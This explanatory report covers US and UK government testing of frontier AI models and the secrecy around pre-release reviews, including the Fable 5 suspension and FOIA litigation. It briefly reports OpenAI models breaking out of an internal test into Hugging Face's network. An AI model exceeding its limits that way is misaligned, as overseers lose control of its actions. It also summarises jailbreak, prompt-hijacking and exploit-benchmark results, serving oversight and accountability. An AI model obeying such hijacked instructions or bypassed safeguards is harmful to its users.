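Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. The full report is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so staff were evidently still editing it on the day it came out. It does not mention a halt.

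In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model then about six months old, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then about four months old. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long ones.

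The American models in the comparison included Mythos Preview. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

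The first row comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, which range from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

CAISI's findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which have no malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI warned that these results understate the risk, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its training to refuse.

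GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent obeys them instead of its user. All 31 public attacks that CAISI tried failed. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed models, against attacks that an automated system kept improving.

The two governments published their assessment of Kimi K3 six days later, on 23 July. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July, so the findings were public before that date. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious milestone, running code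 of its own choice on the target, which the best models reached on about half of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could beat a well-protected company.

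The institutes called the results preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Their figure of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 is higher than the 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report. They did not explain the difference, though it is too small to affect the ranking.

On 17 September, CAISI published a third assessment after the halt, this time of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite it in their study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and note that CAISI ranked the model first among open-weight models for hacking ability.

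CAISI published as many model assessments in the hundred days after the reported halt as in the year before it. Either the instruction never covered Chinese models, or officials relaxed it within about five weeks. The first explanation fits Hsiao's wording and the administration's plan for AI, under which CAISI is to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. In either case, CAISI would not have had to change its practice on American models, because it was not publishing reports on them.

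### Did CAISI expose only Chinese weaknesses?

The centre published six reports on Chinese models and none on American ones, although Lutnick had told it to test American models as well as to assess foreign adversaries' AI.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. The Chinese models were open-weight, so CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek or Z.ai and owed them no confidentiality. It ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented. If CAISI published an embarrassing report on an unreleased American model, it could lose the developer's goodwill. But the two institutes took that risk in 2024 when they published their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic continued to work with both governments.

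The reports also included findings favourable to Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. Its estimate of China's lag also fell, from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May to about six for GLM-5.2 in July. An agency that wanted only to flatter American companies would have had reason to withhold these findings.

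CAISI did publish some findings about American models. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, which means it was far better than the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at turning browser flaws into attacks. This is a finding about a dangerous capability, but CAISI used it to show that GLM-5.2 was behind. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help, so the score probably came from the same cooperation whose results CAISI otherwise kept private. The institutes revealed less in the Kimi K3 assessment, where their written findings refer only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

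The charge is strongest on safeguards. CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and its American rivals with public jailbreaks, which developers can study and block in advance. In 2024, UK AISI used its own attack against Claude. CAISI has published no comparable test of a current American model using attacks that the developer has not seen.

The companies have partly filled the gap with their own tests. In a study by Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The findings may well be correct, but Anthropic sells Claude and chose the attacks. CAISI publicly checked DeepSeek's and Z.ai's claims against its own tests, and a similar check on Claude would help readers of Anthropic's study.

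### Two letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made the first known request from Congress to resume publication. On 30 June, before any of the later reports had appeared, he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The letter's text is in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

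Budd's argument was mainly about competitiveness. He wrote that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The executive order had put the National Security Agency in charge of deciding when to share some assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported a role for the agency and wanted it to work with CAISI. He accepted that some secrecy was necessary and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

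Budd did not argue that people have a right to know what the government finds in the models they use every day. His best example, the DeepSeek report, concerned a foreign product. The administration could meet many of his letter's requests by publishing more reports on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 17 days after the letter, though there is no evidence that the letter prompted it.

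Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He objected that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its own AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study how closely those models follow the party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna warned that AI could let the party spread its messages directly to audiences around the world.

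He was right that the results had disappeared from CAISI's reports. In December 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points it went along with. The share was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. The GLM-5.2 report has no such section, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking and the safeguards against it.

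But the halt cannot be why these results stopped appearing, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May already lacked them. CAISI may have dropped the tests, or it may have run them and withheld the findings. Khanna called it a "refusal to publish", which assumes that CAISI had findings.

Khanna sent Lutnick four questions and asked for a reply by 1 September. In one, he asked why the White House had reportedly removed two heads of the centre, why CAISI had reportedly taken down documents about its agreements with companies, and why its reports had been blocked. In the others, he asked about the dangers of Kimi K3, how the department would manage without a permanent director, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. No public reply to him or to Budd is known. Neither man asked for a report on any particular American model, so full answers to both letters could still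 have left the largest gap in the record unfilled.

### What has appeared since November

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). Two former officials cited in the story said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, at the White House's request. Critics feared that this would let politicians alter or tone down the centre's findings. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned his scientific advisers to report on risks.

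The agency's description was too sweeping. The GLM-5.3 assessment was only seven weeks old, and in October the centre had published guidance with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. That guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents might take serious actions nobody told them to take. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The guidance contains no test results for any model.

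The centre published again on 24 November, 16 days after the Associated Press story. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. The guide may help other testers design better studies, but it does not report how much uplift any particular model provides.

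By early December the centre had gone 11 weeks without publishing a model assessment. This gap is not yet a sign of a second halt, because the centre had gone 20 weeks between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, before anyone reported an order to stop.

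## What does the US government keep secret about its reviews before release?

Officials were carrying out Executive Order 14409 when they reportedly halted CAISI's reports. The order classifies only one part of the new review system, the process for measuring how well a model can hack, but the White House has also withheld most of the rest, including the rules for developers who submit a model. In June 2026, before those rules existed, the government forced two Anthropic models off the market because of a finding it had not published.

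### What Trump ordered

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the reviews: the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, got only a consulting role.

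The officials first had to build a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but Trump did not mention sharing them with the public.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Trump's wording doesn't make clear whether this means deciding on a particular model, setting the threshold or both.

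The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

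Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The public may have to wait longer, and Trump set no limit on how long the partners can have a model to themselves.

Trump wrote that nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. A developer can therefore decline the review without breaking the order.

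| Part of the system | Does the order make it classified? | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Yes | It measures cyber capability |
| Threshold for a covered model | Yes, as part of that process | No figure or definition |
| Decision on a particular model | Not stated | No official list of covered models |
| Voluntary framework | No | Leaked outline |
| Government access to a model | No, but nondisclosure rules apply | Up to 30 days, with secure storage |
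| Choice of trusted partners | No | Purpose, but no criteria |

The order mentions the nondisclosure rules alongside protections for intellectual property, so they are probably mainly meant to protect a developer's secrets while the government has the model. Trump left officials to write the rules.

The order is also narrower than the two institutes' 2024 testing. The threshold depends on hacking ability alone, so a model could be very good at biology without meeting it. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions does not count either. OpenAI models did this in July 2026, when they broke out of an internal test and into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

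### Is there a good reason to classify the benchmark?

Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, acknowledged in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy may also stop a developer from tuning a model to score just below the threshold.

Hickok objects that the order offers no substitute for public scrutiny. Trump did not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Journalists, academics and smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it equally to every company. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and keep records that courts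 and outside experts can eventually examine.

Trump did not exempt the review system from the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies can use the Act's existing exemptions to withhold classified material. Hickok's claim that nobody can obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests is therefore too strong.

A second objection is that the government could make mistakes that no outside expert is in a position to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA helps to write the test and its director then decides who has passed. If the benchmark is poor, the government may delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, whose staff already do classified work, run the tests while the NSA's director keeps the final decision. This would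 provide an independent check without publishing anything, so it would improve the decisions more than the public's knowledge of them.

Developers have a similar problem because they cannot examine the benchmark or compare their treatment with a rival's. The federation warned that some may see too little benefit in taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted the same risk of gaps if major developers decline, and that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about tests. Trump therefore did not take away a public right to see results. But the new system classifies a central part of the work, so officials would have to declassify information that they could previously have chosen to publish.

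### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

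The public knows about the contents mostly from people whom officials briefed at those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered frontier model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and risks to national security. The framework does not clearly define either condition, so officials have a lot of discretion, and a developer who has read the framework still cannot work out whether a model is covered. The national security condition might also include dangers other than hacking, even though the order does not mention any.

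The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described two opposite complaints about this exemption. One was that it spares developers of open models a review but also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington. The other came from some makers of open models, who feared the exemption would hurt them because customers might prefer a closed product that the government had reviewed.

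During the 30-day review, a submitted model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's employees. If so, the limit would affect how companies use unreleased models internally, which earlier AI governance proposals often overlooked. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, and outsiders cannot tell which is meant without the text.

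Several officials take part in the review, rather than a single agency. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

The list of trusted partners is also private. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the British government did not answer the outlet's questions. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. The Federation of American Scientists warned that without published criteria, well-connected companies may get access ahead of smaller infrastructure operators that need it more.

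### An unclassified document that stayed private

Axios pointed out to the White House that Trump had classified the benchmark but not the framework. An official replied that the White House would not "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Governments do keep many unclassified documents private, but the official did not explain in that reply what harm publishing this one would do.

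The official could have given better reasons. A description of how the government stores submitted models might help someone steal them, and developers may have revealed confidential plans while negotiating the terms. Either reason would justify removing some passages, but wouldn't explain why the public cannot read the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners, especially since several competing companies have already seen them.

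Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is an odd fit with voluntary rules because publicity is one of the few ways to put pressure on a company that ignores them. Here, the public does not know what the companies have agreed to or which of them are taking part.

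Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for keeping the public safe. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the evaluations are also private, so outsiders can't judge whether the benchmarks are relevant or good. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat co-sponsoring a frontier AI bill, wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

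Opponents of regulation were also unhappy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might burden companies more than Biden's policy had. He worried that officials can make arbitrary demands of companies when nobody can read the rules. By August, one case seemed to support this concern.

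### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The US government and UK AISI had helped test its safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to Anthropic said officials had not objected.

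Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak and reported it to the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

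On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe further. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick imposing export controls.

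The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on export-control law, so he did not need the new review system. The clause ruling out mandatory licences did not stop him, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written export-control powers for AI systems that people use online. The episode made the voluntary review look less voluntary. An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration.

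### What was the finding?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Administration officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, but Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

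Anthropic's later account sounds somewhat more serious. According to Anti-Abuse's summary, Anthropic said the model had found several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Defenders write such code to prove that a flaw is real, but it also brings an attacker closer to a working attack. Anthropic still considered this routine security work and said that similar prompts worked on several less restricted models.

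Some outside experts did see Amazon's report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that officials' reaction was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS NewsHour that many cybersecurity experts who had read the report also thought the government had overreacted.

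These opinions carry some weight, but Moussouris got the report from the company that wanted the controls lifted. No one outside the government, including Moussouris, could say whether officials had reproduced the jailbreak or tried it on competing models, or whether they had evidence beyond Amazon's report. People who had not read the report could not even check how much the jailbreak let users do, which was the basic point in dispute.

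Outsiders also could not tell whether the jailbreak was the only reason for the suspension. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Post, write that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models. Even a short technical account from officials would have let readers judge whether the jailbreak was serious enough to explain the suspension on its own.

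### Did urgency justify acting first?

If the officials were right about the jailbreak, the argument for acting quickly is strong. They believed Mythos was more dangerous than any other model on the market. If anyone with an account could get past Fable 5's safeguards, attackers could use it for as long as it stayed online. A proper public assessment takes weeks. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model's release. Publishing the technique while the model was still available would also have taught it to more people.

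A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have stepped in if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the issue was serious but should be easy to resolve.

Officials gave Anthropic little detail, although the company needed to understand the jailbreak to fix it. Anthropic says it had to use a report it had seen to infer what had prompted the directive. Urgency can justify suspending a model before publishing the evidence, but it does not explain why officials told the company so little.

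Urgency became a weaker reason for secrecy once there was a fix. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access returned on 1 July. By then the company had trained a filter that, according to Anti-Abuse's summary, blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts.

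Officials might still have had reason to withhold the exact prompts. If Anthropic was right that similar prompts worked on other models, publishing them could have helped people misuse those models. But in that case Fable 5 had added little to the danger, and the argument for suspending it was weak. If Anthropic was wrong and only its own models were affected, the filter had removed most of the risk of publishing. Either way, the government could have told the public how serious the flaws were and whether it had tested other models, without publishing the prompts.

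No government report on the jailbreak is known. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The new filter meant to fix the jailbreak also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, and Mythos 5 remained available only to selected American organisations.

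### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The company made it generally available on 9 July, after what Forlini described as close work with the government. The public had even less information than in Anthropic's case, because no directive was published and OpenAI issued no statement disputing the evidence.

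Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Officials may have judged that GPT-5.6 did reach that bar, or they may have lowered it. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been cautious after seeing what had happened to its competitor. These explanations have different implications for how dangerous GPT-5.6 was, and customers could not tell which was right.

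### Nine questions from five senators

On 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials about both cases. Schiff's office (2026) published the letter.

The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers. Their main argument, like that of Ted Budd, the Republican who had asked for CAISI's reports to resume, was about competition with China. If Washington can cut off an American model without notice, they wrote, customers and allies will plan for that risk, and some will choose Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The rise may have had other causes, but it illustrates their concern that secrecy can damage the industry it is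 meant to protect.

They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, to nine questions. In summary, they wanted to know:

- the public process and standards for deciding that a model is a security risk;
- the legal authority for restrictions, including those on foreign nationals inside the country;
- which agencies and officials make the decisions, and what CAISI's role is;
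- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company can see the evidence, reply to it and appeal;
- the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions;
- the legal authority for changes that officials ask a developer to make, and how they record those requests;
- how the government will avoid cutting off customers and allies who pose no threat;
- whether its actions so far could push users towards Chinese models.

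The senators' question about criteria is most relevant to Fable 5. They asked how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a developer can repair, and a capability that makes a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic and the government had disagreed about this in June. The question about informal requests would cover a case such as GPT-5.6, where a company changes its plans after a conversation and there is no order for the public to read.

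The 30 days ran out in early September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it, in a letter that Semafor first reported. On 30 October the government refused to give the seven-page document to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists national security among the government's stated reasons, although the official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that the framework was unclassified.

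## Can freedom-of-information law open the records?

Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It asked for the rules of the review system, not test results, so even a complete win would not tell the public how dangerous a particular model is. But the case shows which obstacles a request for results would probably meet. Britain has a similar law, with different obstacles.

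### How a US request works

A requester writes to the agency that holds the records and describes them. The agency has 20 working days to respond, though it can extend the deadline and often misses it. It must make a reasonable search and may withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions. If part of a document is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

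Four exemptions matter here:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the government got from someone else.
- Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies that the government could keep private in a lawsuit, such as policy advice given before a decision, or legal advice.

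If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. Only the government knows what is in the documents, so courts usually expect it to produce a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. The index describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. A judge can also read the documents in private, but in national-security cases, judges tend to accept an official's sworn explanation if it is specific and plausible.

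FOIA does not cover the whole White House. The Office of the National Cyber Director has to answer requests, but the White House Office, where the president's closest advisers work, does not. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* page states that it does not process requests for the White House Office. This exemption may matter more for test results if the US testing centre now reports informally to a White House office, as two former officials suggested in November. A spoken report leaves no document to request, and FOIA may not cover a written one if only the president's advisers have a copy.

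### Protect Democracy's case

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the voluntary framework, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

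The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. In its report for April to June, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) counted 144 backlogged requests, although it had received only 13 new ones in those three months. The science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver the request by another route. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request.

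Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) gave three reasons for the hurry:

- GOLD EAGLE appeared to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to extend it.
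- Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so several could go through the review before the public saw its rules.
- OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of the July break-in at Hugging Face within about six weeks, but they could not know whether the government's review tested for that kind of failure.

The science office released the first records quickly, with 132 pages out by 15 September. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, but the pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

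Protect Democracy narrowed its request the same day, in a joint report to the court. Bot Mutiny reports that the group now wanted only the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. This left out most of the internal discussion, which Exemption 5 would probably have protected anyway, and the separate request for a list of the developers taking part in the review.

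The government's answer of 30 October covered all four agencies. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The Vaughn index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, lists these records:

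| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The answer took 12 weeks, which is fast by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026) describes a record backlog across the government and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Department of Education. The lawsuit may have sped up the answer but had not produced the framework. When Bot Mutiny reported on the refusal on 6 November, it found no court ruling on the exemptions, and no later ruling is known.

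### Was the framework classified?

Protect Democracy interpreted the White House official's August remark about not having to "broadcast" unclassified documents as an admission that the framework was not classified. It told the court that it was not seeking classified information, the benchmarks, or the threshold at which a model counts as covered. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it argued that Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking method and that officials had already shared the framework with private companies. In October, the government nevertheless claimed Exemption 1 for the framework.

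The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) explained that Exemption 1 covers information only if it meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classification, and officials have properly classified it under that order. A document therefore does not qualify just because it is sensitive.

The August remark and the October claim could both be right. For example, the framework might be mostly unclassified but contain a few classified passages, such as ones about the threshold. Protect Democracy itself assumed that the framework refers to the classified benchmarks. But if only a few passages are classified, the government should find it hard to justify withholding all seven pages, because it has to release whatever it can separate from them.

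Officials might also have classified the document after August. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision and the government has not already made the information public. A judge might still ask what had changed.

The companies may have seen a different text from the one listed in the index. Forlini reported that they met at the White House on 4 August to review the "current draft", while the index lists a version dated 31 July. If officials had shown them a classified document, the companies' staff would normally have needed security clearances. An unclassified version or briefing would not have required clearances, but the government could also release it to the public.

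The simplest possibility is that the official was wrong. An anonymous remark to a reporter is not a formal classification decision, and a court is unlikely to treat it as one. The government wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is close to the "exceptionally grave damage" that Executive Order 13526 requires for Top Secret, the highest level. Harm on that scale is hard to reconcile with the fact that officials had told several companies about the document's contents.

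### The government's other reasons

Even if the court rejected Exemption 1, the government would have two more grounds for withholding the framework. One is Exemption 3, for which it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Protect Democracy had cited to show urgency. That law protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. The framework is a set of government rules, so the law seems a poor fit unless some passages repeat what companies told officials.

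Exemption 5 also looks doubtful for a finished document that outsiders have seen, because its protection for internal debate mainly covers advice given before a decision. But the government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. Outsiders can't tell how strong that claim is without more detail about who wrote the framework and for whom.

The government has a better case on the draft executive order, because Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal advice. Surprisingly, the government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no finished legal opinion. Officials may not have written one, or their search may have missed it.

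The messages about trusted partners are harder to decide whether to release. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office, and a customer list is a typical commercial secret. A list of the organisations with early access might also help a hacker look for targets among those left out. But the messages record the government's decisions as well as the companies' information. Officials could black out the names and still release the number of organisations approved and any reasons they gave.

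The index revealed that officials were sending companies the names of approved partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. So they had begun to decide who could use powerful models before they finished the rules for doing so. The index also describes these messages as about access to a "covered model" before its release, which suggests that officials had treated at least one model as covered.

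### How British law differs

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also gives public bodies 20 working days to answer. Requests for UK AISI's records now go to its parent department, the Cabinet Office, which can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600. A requester can challenge a refusal for free, first by asking for an internal review and then by complaining to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can read the withheld material and order its release. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

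British law differs from American law mainly in its public-interest test. Under many British exemptions, the department has to release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. An American agency that properly relies on one of the four exemptions above does not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

| Reason for secrecy | US law | UK law |
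|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1, if properly classified | Section 24, with a public-interest test |
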